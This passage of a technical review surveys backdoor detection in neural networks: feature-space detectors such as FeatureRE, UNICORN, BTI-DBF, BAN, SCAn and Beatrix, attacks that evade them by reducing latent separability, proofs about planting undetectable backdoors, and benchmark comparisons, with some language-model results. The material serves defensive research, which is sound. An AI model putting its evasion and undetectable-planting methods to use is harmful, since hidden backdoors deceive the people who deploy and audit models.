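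*ProtegoFed* (2026) applies the approach to language models, where a trigger is not an image. It builds on earlier work that converts the training signal from each example into frequencies and groups the results to find altered examples. "Frequency" here means how quickly the numbers change along a list of gradients or weights, so it is not directly related to whether a person could see the trigger.

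## From 2022: detectors that search the network's internal features

The warp evaded Neural Cleanse, STRIP and both frequency detectors, but *BaDExpert* could still detect it from the network's outputs. The network must distinguish warped images from clean ones to send them to the target class. From 2022, researchers built detectors that look for this distinction in the network's internal features, where triggered images may have something in common even if their pixels do not. For invisible triggers, they tested mainly on the warp, known as WaNet, and BppAttack, which slightly coarsens an image's colours.

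### Searching for the trigger's effect

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) moved the search from pixels to features in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. Their detector, FeatureRE, starts from the observation that once a network recognises a universal trigger, it outputs the target class whatever else is in the picture. Some group of features must therefore take similar values in all triggered images, and those values must determine the output regardless of the other features.

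FeatureRE cuts the network in two at its last convolutional layer. Part A computes features from the image, and part B computes the answer from the features. The search has two unknowns: a mask m that selects features, and a function F that alters images. F is itself a small neural network, so it can bend or recolour a whole picture instead of only adding a patch. For a candidate target class t, the search minimises

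ℓ(t, B((1 − m) · a + m · p)),

where a stands for the features of a clean image, and p for the average of the selected features over images altered by F. In other words, the detector overwrites a few features of a clean image with the values that F produces, and checks whether the network now answers t.

Without further limits, the search could find such a change in any network. FeatureRE therefore requires F to alter images only slightly, the selected features to vary little across the altered images, and the mask to cover at most 5% of the features. It flags the model if overwriting the features sends more than 80% of the images to the candidate class.

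With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE caught 18 of 20 CIFAR-10 models with the warp trigger and wrongly flagged 1 of 20 clean models. K-arm, a faster relative of Neural Cleanse that also looks for a patch, caught 9 of the 20 models with the warp trigger. Both detectors caught all 20 models with a visible patch. FeatureRE also caught four of five models with Li and colleagues' noise trigger, which differs for each image, and wrongly flagged none of five clean models.

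Accuracy depended on the position of the cut. Averaged over four kinds of trigger, it was 86.5% with the cut at the ninth layer and 94.75% with the cut at the last convolutional layer. This fits the idea that a trigger's effect is mixed with other features early in the network and becomes more distinct later.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, kept the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but let the search choose how to describe the image before applying them. The altered image is

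x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · p),

where φ converts the image into another description, φ⁻¹ converts it back, and p is now the pattern. If φ leaves the pixels as they are, this is the formula of Neural Cleanse. A regular wave shows why another description can help. The wave changes every pixel, but in a list of frequencies it occupies only a few entries, so a small mask is enough.

UNICORN learns φ and φ⁻¹ as two neural networks while it looks for the mask and pattern. It minimises the penalty for missing the candidate class, under four limits:

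- Converting an image and converting it back must nearly restore it.
- The mask may cover about 10% of the new description.
- The altered image must resemble the original, with an SSIM above 0.85.
- A small group of features must force the candidate class even when the other features come from different images.

In one type of network, the last limit raised the success rate of the recovered triggers from 64.6% to 94.3%. However, adding the same limit to Neural Cleanse raised its accuracy on models with a photo-filter trigger only from 52.5% to 55%, because its search could not represent the filter, even with a better test of the features.

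UNICORN flags a model if a recovered trigger sends more than 90% of images to one class. It caught 18 of 20 models with the warp, 20 of 20 with the photo filter and 19 of 20 with a visible patch, and wrongly flagged 1 of 20 clean models. Neural Cleanse caught 8, 2 and 19, and also wrongly flagged 1 clean model. For BppAttack, Wang and colleagues report only how often the recovered trigger worked, which was 99.3% of the time for UNICORN and 55.8% for Neural Cleanse. This is weaker evidence of detection, because a powerful search may find working triggers in clean models too.

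The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from the US research programme that funded both detectors, suggests that such searches work because a backdoored model's output often changes little when an input carrying the trigger is slightly altered. A search can therefore succeed with an approximate trigger, which is easier to find than the exact one.

Both detectors also assume that an altered image looks much like the original, which narrows their search to smaller changes. A faint trigger fits this assumption, but one that conspicuously changed the whole picture might fall outside the search.

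### Separating the clean features first

FeatureRE and UNICORN have to repeat their search for every class. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, avoided this by starting from what the defender already has, which is clean images. Their method, BTI-DBF, first looks for the features the network needs for its normal work. It chooses a mask m that minimises

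ℓ(y, B(a · m)) − ℓ(y, B(a · (1 − m)))

over the clean images, where y is the correct label. The selected features should be enough for the right answer, and the remaining ones should lead to a wrong answer.

BTI-DBF then trains a network to alter images so that the selected features change as little as possible and the remaining ones change as much as possible, while each image stays close to the original. The detector feeds the altered images to the model and takes the most frequently predicted class as the suspected target. The search took about a minute on CIFAR-10, less than a twentieth of the time UNICORN took.

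Xu, Huang and colleagues ran each detector five times on ten backdoored models per trigger and counted how often it identified the right target class. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Warp | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| BppAttack | 16% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

Every model in this test had a backdoor, so the scores do not measure false alarms. The scores also conflict with FeatureRE's own results on the warp. The measures differ, since a detector can correctly flag a model but name the wrong class, but the settings probably mattered too. Another team later found that, on their own models, FeatureRE's standard settings failed even on a visible patch.

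A detector can identify a backdoor's target class without accurately recovering the trigger. BTI-DBF identified the right class every time for an overlay blended into the picture, but *REFINE* (2025) found that the pattern BTI-DBF recovered for this kind of trigger differed greatly from the real one. For a visible patch, the recovered pattern was close. This inaccuracy matters much more to a defender who wants to clean triggered images than to one who only wants to reject the model.

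In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a flaw in the first step of BTI-DBF. The mask can satisfy the formula by selecting nearly all features, leaving nowhere to look for a backdoor. They added a penalty λ|m| on the size of the mask, similar to the one in Neural Cleanse. In their tests, this raised the number of models caught from 5 to 18 out of 20 for a visible patch, and from 7 to 18 for the warp. Without the penalty, BTI-DBF already caught all 20 models with BppAttack.

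Their own detector, BAN, combines the corrected mask with noise in the network's weights. It multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, and chooses the noise that maximises the network's errors on clean images:

max ℓ(y, f(x; (1 + δ)w, (1 + ξ)b)), with δ and ξ at most ε.

On CIFAR-10, ε was 0.3. Such noise spreads a clean network's errors over many classes, but in a backdoored network it tends to activate the shortcut to the target class, so the errors concentrate there. BAN strengthens this effect by passing on only the features that the mask did not select, and flags the model if its predictions concentrate in one class.

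Xu, Liu and colleagues ran 5,000 clean images through a small network under these conditions. A clean version of the network assigned 419 of them to the class in question, while a version with a visible-patch backdoor assigned 3,607.

### Five detectors on the same models

Xu, Liu and colleagues also compared the detectors on CIFAR-10. For each trigger, they trained 20 models in each of three types of network. Each entry in the table combines the three types, so it is out of 60 models. The BTI-DBF results are for the corrected version.

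| Models | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (false alarms) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Visible patch | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended noise | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Pattern that differs between images | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| Warp | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| BppAttack | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |

The paper describes the patch and the blended noise as perceptible. Neural Cleanse caught 115 of the 120 models with one of these triggers, but only 43 of the 120 with the warp or BppAttack. BAN caught 114 of the first group and 117 of the second, with no false alarms. The invisible triggers were therefore harder to find than the visible ones for a detector that looks for a small patch, but not for one that looks at how the network responds.

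Some of the other detectors look less accurate once false alarms are counted. UNICORN caught 55 of 60 models with the warp, but it also flagged a third of the clean models. The researchers had already adjusted its settings because the standard ones flagged every model. They also relaxed FeatureRE's settings. A detector's inventors usually know best how to tune it, so the table may understate how well the older methods can perform.

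BAN also worked on larger pictures. It caught all ten models with the warp on Tiny-ImageNet and all ten on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. It flagged none of the ten clean models on either dataset. On German traffic signs, it caught all 20 models with BppAttack, compared with 13 for Neural Cleanse and 14 for the corrected BTI-DBF.

### Do faint triggers stand out more?

While testing BAN, Xu, Liu and colleagues noticed that some newer detectors did worse than Neural Cleanse on simple visible triggers. They concluded that detectors designed for strong traces in feature space miss these triggers because they leave weaker traces than the warp or BppAttack. If so, a trigger that people cannot see may be easier to find inside the network than a visible one.

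To measure these traces, they had the network classify clean images using only the features the mask did not select, which should be the backdoor's features. A large loss means these features lead the network away from the right answer. The loss was 0.26 for the visible patch and 0.20 for the blended noise, but 2.34 for the warp and 2.80 for BppAttack. A loss of 0.26 corresponds to a probability of about 77% for the correct class, and a loss of 2.34 to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

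These numbers are harder to compare because the masks differed greatly in size. The mask for the patch left about 72% of the features available, which is plenty for recognising ordinary images. The mask for the warp left about 10%, and a network restricted to so few features might do badly even without a backdoor. Mask size can also change abruptly with λ. In one example, raising λ from 0.7 to 0.8 shrank the mask from 7,898 to 597, out of a possible 8,192, and cut the loss from 2.24 to 0.23. The detector used a λ of 0.75.

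The poisoning rate also had a large effect. For the same kind of visible patch, the loss rose from 0.35 at a poisoning rate of 5% to 2.06 at 10% and 4.27 at 50%. A visible patch can therefore leave a trace nearly as strong as the warp's. The warp and BppAttack were also designed for an attacker who controls the training, whereas an attacker can plant the patch through the data alone.

The detectors did not consistently find invisible triggers more easily than visible ones, either. FeatureRE caught about as many models with the visible patch as with the invisible warp, and fewer with BppAttack, which is also invisible. The corrected BTI-DBF did slightly better on the patch than on either invisible trigger. Still, invisible triggers can leave strong traces in the features, and in some tests these were stronger than those of visible triggers.

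A possible reason is that a faint change to the image can switch the network's answer only by acting on especially influential features. None of these experiments tested this conjecture. A test would have to vary a trigger's faintness while keeping its pattern, the poisoning rate and the training method the same.

A detector from 2025 builds on what looks like the opposite premise. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* reasons that a trigger which barely changes the image also causes only a small shift in the features just before the final layer. For each class k, the method computes the shortest shift s that would move all the defender's clean images into that class:

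minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (wₖ − wⱼ) · (s + x̂ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j.

Here x̂ᵢ stands for the features of image i, and wₖ for the final layer's weights for class k. With only two classes, the shortest shift has length D / ‖wₖ − wⱼ‖, where D is the largest lead that class j has over class k on any clean image. Training with a backdoor tends to move the target class's boundary towards the clean images, which makes D smaller. The method flags the class whose shift is unusually short as the target class.

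This applies the idea of Neural Cleanse to features, without assuming that the trigger is a patch. It still looks for one shift that works on every image, so a source-specific trigger might not produce an unusually short shift. The researchers report that fine-tuning with the computed shift removed backdoors better than existing defences, across different attack types and three image collections. Removal depends on identifying the right class, so it measures detection, but only indirectly.

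The premise that faint triggers cause small shifts can be compatible with the conjecture about influential features, because a small shift can still change the network's answer if it acts on the features that matter most. Tajalli and colleagues' footprint measurements were inconclusive.

### Triggers that work only on some classes or images

Most of these searches look for a change that works on all images. Two other detectors use feature statistics to find triggers that do not behave this way.

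Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) first measured how badly source-specific triggers defeat the early detectors in *Demon in the Variant*. They trained 1,376 traffic-sign models with triggers pasted onto the pictures. Neural Cleanse flagged the true target class in only 89 of the models (6.5%). It also flagged 3,096 ordinary classes, 5.4% of those tested, so a flag was almost no evidence that a class was the target.

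That result helps to interpret *Invisible Backdoor Attacks*, which tested faint source-specific triggers and found that Neural Cleanse also missed the target class and flagged others. In the larger test, Neural Cleanse flagged more than two wrong classes per model on average, and the triggers included a plain box, so a visible trigger can also evade Neural Cleanse in this way.

STRIP also did poorly, even though Tang and colleagues helped it by blending each input only with images from the class on which the trigger works. A real defender would not know that class. To catch 95% of the triggered images, STRIP had to flag 54.2% of the clean ones.

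Their own detector, SCAn, treats the features r of an image as a sum,

r = μ + ε,

where μ is typical of the class and ε is variation within it. In face recognition, μ describes the person, and ε covers things such as pose and expression. SCAn assumes that this variation follows the same pattern in every class, and estimates it from a small set of clean images. It then compares two explanations for each class: one group of images with a single μ, or two groups with different values of μ and the same variation. If a statistical test, the likelihood-ratio test, favours two groups strongly enough, SCAn reports the class as contaminated.

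Suppose a class consists of equal numbers of clean and altered images, and the two groups lie two standard deviations apart along one feature. Their combined distribution has a single peak, with no gap for a clustering method to find. But if the variance of a normal class is 1, the variance of this one is 1 + ¼ × 2² = 2. A detector that compares the class's variance with the normal value can pick up the difference.

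SCAn needs about 50 triggered images for its comparison before it can reliably detect further ones, according to *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022). By then, somebody using a backdoor to get past a face-recognition lock could have entered dozens of times. The paper also objects that SCAn relies on a difference between the two groups' averages, which can be small when every image has its own trigger, and on features being normally distributed. In the paper's test, about 60% of them were not.

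Their detector, Beatrix, looks at which features are active together. A convolutional layer produces many feature maps, each of which records how strongly one feature appears at each position in the image. If the rows of v are these maps, the Gram matrix is

G = v vᵀ.

Each entry is the sum of the position-by-position products of two maps. For example, if two maps have two positions each and both are (1, 0), their entry is 1. If one is (1, 0) and the other is (0, 1), their entry is 0, although each map's average is unchanged. The matrix therefore contains information that the averages do not. Beatrix also computes versions of the matrix from higher powers of the features, which give more weight to strong activations.

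For each entry, Beatrix records the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) among clean images of the class that the model predicts. It measures how far each of a new image's entries falls outside the median plus or minus 10 MADs, and averages the result over all entries. The defender sets the threshold from clean images, for example so that 95% of them pass.

Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix on a trigger that differs from one image to the next. The models still correctly classified 81% to 96% of images given a trigger made for a different image, so the trigger was specific to each image. Li and colleagues' face-recognition trigger had failed the same kind of check. Beatrix had an F1 score of 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method.

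The main tests used 30 clean images per class, but Beatrix could still identify the target class with eight. It also worked when up to five of the 30 supposedly clean images carried a trigger. This is especially useful against invisible triggers, because a person checking the images by eye could easily miss a few.

### When an attacker knows what the detector looks for

Some detectors rely on latent separability, meaning that triggered and clean images are clearly separated in feature space. An attacker who knows this can make the two much harder to separate, and these detectors then lose much of their accuracy. When Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE against an attacker who knew the method, its detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The attack also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%, which a customer who knew roughly what accuracy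 to expect might notice.

BAN did better against attacks designed to make the features of clean and triggered images hard to separate. Xu, Liu and colleagues report that it still detected models backdoored by two such attacks, one of which used a trigger that was both source-specific and sample-specific. They attribute this to the noise BAN adds to the network's weights, which lets it test the network itself and rely less on a visible gap between the two sets of features.

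The evidence for BTI-DBF concerns removing backdoors. Xu, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends to some extent on latent separability. Against an attack that reduces this separability, the method still cut the attack success rate from 81.5% to 1.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 94.7% to 92.3%.

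## From 2022: proofs about when a backdoor can be detected at all

Tests alone cannot settle whether some future detector could catch every backdoor, because after an attack defeats one detector, a better detector may follow, and then a better attack. From 2022, several groups tried to answer the question mathematically.

### What "undetectable" means in a proof

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave a precise definition. They compare an honest training procedure, which produces a clean model, with an attacker's procedure, which produces a backdoored model and a secret key. Whoever holds the key can change the model's answer to any input by altering that input slightly. An examiner receives a model and runs a test A, which outputs 1 for "backdoored". The advantage of the test is

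|Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(clean model) = 1]|.

A test that flags 70% of backdoored models and 20% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.5, while one that flags 40% of both has an advantage of 0 and is no better than guessing. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of n, the size of the problem. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every power of n.

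This definition doesn't depend on whether people can see the trigger, because the examiner has to judge a model and may never see a triggered input. A separate requirement is that the altered input be close to the original by some mathematical measure. A backdoor could be undetectable in this sense, or easy to detect, whether or not people can see its trigger.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker who supplies the trained model can plant an undetectable backdoor in three situations:

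| What the examiner has | Models covered | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers to queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| The weights, architecture and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| The weights, architecture and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type | Sparse PCA, a statistical problem, is hard |

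A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on such functions. The lattice problems concern short vectors in grids with many dimensions. Cryptographers use these problems to build encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

In the first situation, the examiner cannot find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. In the second, every efficient test, including spectral signatures, must fail unless it can also solve the lattice problem. Goldwasser and colleagues call this second kind of result a "proof-of-concept". Most networks go through many more rounds of training after their random start, and whether these backdoors would survive that training remained an open question.

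In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that a deep network can be backdoored so that even an examiner with unlimited computing power and all the weights gains only a small advantage in detecting the backdoor. The advantage is at most roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where the first layer compresses n input values to m.

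The proof has three conditions. The first layer must consist of random numbers that training leaves unchanged. In the remaining layers, a change in the input must not produce a much larger or much smaller change in the output. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are.

Unlike the other backdoors in this report, this one lets the attacker find very different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output, and it involves no target class. Honestly trained models of this type also contain such pairs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody without the secret can find them in a reasonable time. The backdoored and honestly trained models are therefore nearly identical, and the attacker's advantage comes from knowing the secret.

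### Triggers and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a defender who has the training data still cannot distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They added hats to photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The trained network then tended to label other pictures containing a hat as cats. A program cannot determine from the data alone whether an attacker added the hats or the cats wore them in the original photographs.

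Some triggers arise without an attacker. When a network is trained on the unaltered ImageNet data, adding a small tennis ball to another picture can change the network's answer to "tennis ball". On CIFAR-10, antlers make a network more likely to answer "deer". These examples are not a formal proof, but they show that the task of finding a backdoor is not fully defined until someone specifies how a backdoor differs from other patterns.

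Khaddaj and colleagues chose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with a certain feature when the training set contains exactly k such images. They used the margin, a measure of how clearly the model favours the correct label. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of one more training image with that feature. Another photograph of a rare dog breed helps the model to recognise that breed, while another photograph with some sky in it changes very little.

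The assumption follows partly from what a backdoor must do. Before the attack, the model should rarely give the attacker's label to triggered images, so g(0) is low. If the attack works, g is high once all the altered images are in the training set, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. However, the detector measures the strength at one k, and the steep part may lie elsewhere.

Khaddaj and colleagues estimated the strengths by training 100,000 models per attack, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They used these models to calculate how much every training image affects the model's output on every other. Altered images should reinforce one another strongly, so the detector searches for groups of images with the largest total effect on each other. It scores each image by how often it appears in such groups. The defender then removes the 10% of images with the highest scores and trains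 a new model.

They tested eight attacks. The table gives the share of triggered images that the retrained model labelled correctly in three of them.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poisoning rate | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5% poisoning rate | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
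| Correct labels, 10% poisoning rate | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

In all eight tests, the new detector brought this share to between 83% and 85%. ISPL, an earlier method, did slightly better in six tests and worse in the other two, both of which used correct labels. ISPL assumes that altered images do not help the model classify clean ones, which can be false when the labels are correct.

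The new detector has other drawbacks besides needing 100,000 models. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, only 750 of the 50,000 images carry a trigger, so at least 4,250 of the 5,000 images it removes are clean, a false positive rate of at least 8.6%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points across the eight tests.

One of the attacks violated the assumption. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the trigger's measured strength was close to zero and separated altered images from clean ones with an AUROC of only 60.9%. The half of the data used for training already contained about 1,250 altered images, probably enough for the network to learn the trigger fully, so adding one more made no difference. When the researchers trained on 30% of the data instead, the AUROC rose to 99.3%. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were altered, which a real defender would not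 know.

### How much data a universal detector would need

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat detection as a statistical decision between two explanations of the training data. Either all N examples come from the clean distribution, or some come from a different distribution chosen by the attacker. They consider four defenders with more and more information:

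- The first has the trained model and some clean examples.
- The second has the training data and some clean examples.
- The third has the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly.
- The fourth also knows the attacker's distribution.

Their main theorem concerns the third defender, who already knows far more than anyone does in practice. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing. If the number is finite but large, a detector that errs at most a share α of the time on every combination needs roughly

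N ≥ √(β|X| · ln(1/(2α)))

training examples. Here |X| is the number of possible examples, and β limits how much the clean and altered distributions may overlap. The square root also appears in the birthday problem, which asks how many people must be in a room before two of them share a birthday. Suppose that each altered example could also be a clean one, and that the attacker merely uses a narrower range of them. Then the only clue is that some examples repeat too often, and in a huge space repeats almost never happen.

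For α = 10% and β = 0.1%, the formula gives about 60 examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements. For CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 examples, it gives at least 10³⁶⁹⁷. The theorem also applies to the first two defenders, because they know less.

Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must make assumptions about the attack or the data, but stress that detection can still work in particular cases. They also link the problem to out-of-distribution detection (recognising inputs unlike the training data). If a program can learn to do this, the second defender can do almost as well as the fourth, given enough clean examples. However, *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) contains a similar impossibility theorem for that task when the range of possible distributions is too broad.

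A detector's success therefore depends on whether its assumption holds for the particular backdoor. A trigger that people cannot see escapes the detector only if it also breaks that assumption.

### When detection is possible

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) asked when a defender can recognise a triggered input while the model is in use. In their setting, the attacker changes the model's answer on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, while changing it on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender can read the whole model and must decide whether a given input is the trigger.

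Without limits on computing time, the answer depends on the VC dimension of the class of models. This is the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can assign every possible combination of labels. The defender's best chance of being right is about

1 − c · VC · ε,

where c is a constant, and it never falls below one half, the result of guessing. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in ten million, VC · ε is 0.0001, and the defender will almost always be right.

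The proof includes a method in which the defender uses the suspect model to label small random samples of inputs, then trains a new model on each sample. The samples are so small that most contain no input affected by the backdoor. The defender rejects an input if most of the new models disagree with the suspect model about it.

This method can take far too long, but a fast version exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class of models from examples. Decision trees classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check whether the input led to an unusually long series. Christiano and colleagues also proved, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defence exists for the broad class of all reasonably small logical circuits. All these results require a random trigger, because planting an undetectable backdoor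 would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger.

Other positive results also depend on explicit conditions. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) proves that a defender can either train a model that resists the backdoor or recognise that the training set is corrupt, provided that the defender knows which kinds of trigger are possible, there is enough data, and a certain VC dimension is finite.

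According to *CBD* (2023), a certified detector must be guaranteed to catch every successful attack under a stated condition and to keep its false positive rate within a limit.

Some guarantees depend on the size of the change to the input. *RPP* (2026) guarantees detection of an altered example if its trigger is larger than a calculated threshold. Trigger size is measured from the squared pixel changes, which also determine PSNR. A very faint trigger could therefore fall outside the guarantee, although the paper reports that triggers below the threshold usually have low attack success rates.

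A trigger that changes the input only slightly can also be easier to defend against. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed averaging a model's answers over many noisy copies of an input. If the true answers vary smoothly, this neutralises any backdoor whose trigger changes the input much less than the noise does. The defender does not need to know whether there is a backdoor, but the method does not protect against larger changes.

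In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) developed the idea of removing backdoors without detecting them. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see. Suppose a program adds numbers but gets 15% of questions wrong, and you want x + y. You can pick a random number u, ask the program for x + u and y − u, and then ask it to add the two results. The program never receives the original question, so an error planted on that question has no effect. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

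The method works because addition has a simple structure. The proofs for machine learning likewise require the correct answers to follow a simple pattern, such as a nearly linear function, and nobody has shown that the labels of photographs follow one.

### Do the proofs apply to real networks?

These proofs arguably concern unusual networks and hypothetical attackers. The 2022 results for an examiner with full access cover only networks with one hidden layer, and the 2026 result requires a fixed random first layer. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, a 2024 extension to further networks and language models relies on cryptographic tools that are still far from practical. Pichler and colleagues' theorem applies to a detector that must work for every conceivable kind of data, but photographs have much structure that a detector can use.

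Most attacks in published tests also work by altering training data, and Goldwasser and colleagues doubted in 2022 that such attacks could be undetectable in their sense. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, supports part of this doubt with a proof. If a network learns the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels of altered examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training.

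Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule was easy to learn, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93%. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both stayed close to 50%, which is no better than guessing, so the attacker had no working backdoor.

This does not make such backdoors easy to detect, because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs with correct labels, and someone who only suspects a backdoor has none. Kaneko also notes that recovering a trigger's rule is a different task from finding out whether a backdoor exists.

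The need for assumptions also appears to matter in practice. Khaddaj and colleagues used ordinary image classifiers with a hat as the trigger, and their own detector's assumption failed on a standard attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) found that detectors with high benchmark scores can fail on backdoored models trained differently from those in the benchmark.

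The objection is strongest for a company that trains its own network on collected data, because the cryptographic results assume an attacker who controls more than that data. A company that downloads a finished model from a stranger cannot rule out such an attacker.

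## 2020 to 2026: comparisons of many attacks and detectors on common tests

Most of the scores so far come from papers that each used their own attacks, networks and settings, so a detector can do well in one paper and badly in another for reasons unrelated to the trigger. Several groups therefore built common tests that run many attacks and defences under the same conditions. *BackdoorBench* (2024), for example, covers 11,492 attack-defence pairs. Such tests can also fill gaps left by individual papers. Of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, a photo collection with 1,000 classes, and few tested attacks that keep the labels correct.

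### Eight opaque triggers and four detectors

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built *TrojanZoo*, an early platform of this kind with eight attacks and 14 defences. They trained ten backdoored models per attack and tested input filters on 100 pairs of clean and triggered images per model. Besides STRIP and Neural Cleanse, they ran NEO, an input filter that covers parts of an image and checks whether the prediction changes, and ABS, which inspects a trained model for neurons that strongly raise the score of one class.

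All the triggers in the detector tests were fully opaque. Both filters ran at a false positive rate of 5%. For Neural Cleanse and ABS, the table gives the anomaly index of the target class, where a value above 2 indicates a backdoor. The second column shows how often each attack still worked on CIFAR-10 when the trigger was 80% transparent.

| Attack | Success with a faint trigger | STRIP: inputs caught | NEO: inputs caught | Neural Cleanse: index | ABS: index |
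|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 7% | 29% | 3.08 | 3.02 |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 13% | 23% | 2.69 | 4.16 |
| Reflection Backdoor | 52.1% | 34% | 29% | 2.48 | 4.10 |
| Targeted Backdoor | 11.5% | 27% | 36% | 2.44 | 15.55 |
| Adversarial Embedding | 74.3% | 7% | 28% | 2.67 | 8.45 |
| Latent Backdoor | 100% | 91% | 29% | 2.12 | 2.88 |
| IMC | 100% | 99% | 29% | 1.66 | 3.15 |
| ESB | 10.3% | 10% | 64% | 0.04 | Not given |

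STRIP did best against the two most effective attacks, Latent Backdoor and IMC. Their triggers affect the network so strongly that they still determine its output after STRIP blends the image with another. Pang and colleagues initially described this as a trade-off for the attacker between effectiveness and evasion. But the pattern depends heavily on those two attacks. STRIP caught only 13% of inputs from TrojanNN, which was nearly as effective. In the 2022 revision of the paper, Pang and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the accuracy of input filters varies by attack.

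Neural Cleanse ranked the attacks in nearly the opposite order from STRIP. It gave BadNets the highest anomaly index and missed IMC, which STRIP caught almost every time. Without ESB, which adds a module to the network and keeps the original weights, the rank correlation between the two detectors' results is about −0.90. Seven attacks are too few to establish a general rule, but all the triggers were opaque, so differences in transparency cannot explain why one detector caught attacks that the other missed.

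The 7% for BadNets is barely above STRIP's false positive rate. In Gao and colleagues' tests, STRIP had caught almost every digit with a small square. The two studies used different images and networks, and either difference could explain the gap. A defender who relied on the published score would have had almost no protection on the models in Pang and colleagues' test.

Making a patch fainter often broke the backdoor. On ten classes of ImageNet photographs, opaque triggers of 3 by 3 pixels succeeded 83% to 100% of the time. When Pang and colleagues used larger patches at 80% transparency, six of the seven attacks succeeded only 11% to 12% of the time, which is close to chance, while the seventh, IMC, still reached 96.6%. Unless a test of faint triggers reports how often each attack worked, readers can't tell whether the detectors were tested on working backdoors.

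### Finding suspicious channels

ABS and the methods that search parameter space both look for units inside the network that have unusual effects. In an image classifier, they usually examine channels. Each channel of a convolutional layer computes one feature at every position in the image. If a backdoor depends on a few channels, those channels should respond to the trigger much more strongly than the rest.

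Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, measured this response with a quantity called trigger-activated change (TAC). For channel k and n clean images, it is

TACₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖fₖ(xᵢ) − fₖ(T(xᵢ))‖,

where fₖ(xᵢ) is the channel's output for image i and T(xᵢ) is the same image with the trigger. If the trigger changes a channel's output by 8 on one image and by 10 on another, its TAC over the two images is 9.

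In the backdoored networks that Xu and Koffas tested, some of the 512 channels in a late layer had much higher TAC values than the others. For each of ten attacks, they removed the backdoor by setting the channels with the highest values to zero, and the network kept good accuracy on clean images. A defender cannot calculate TAC without the trigger, so it is useful for studying backdoors but not for detecting them.

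The weights alone give a rougher indication. A channel's Lipschitz constant K limits how far its output can move when its input changes:

‖fₖ(x) − fₖ(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖.

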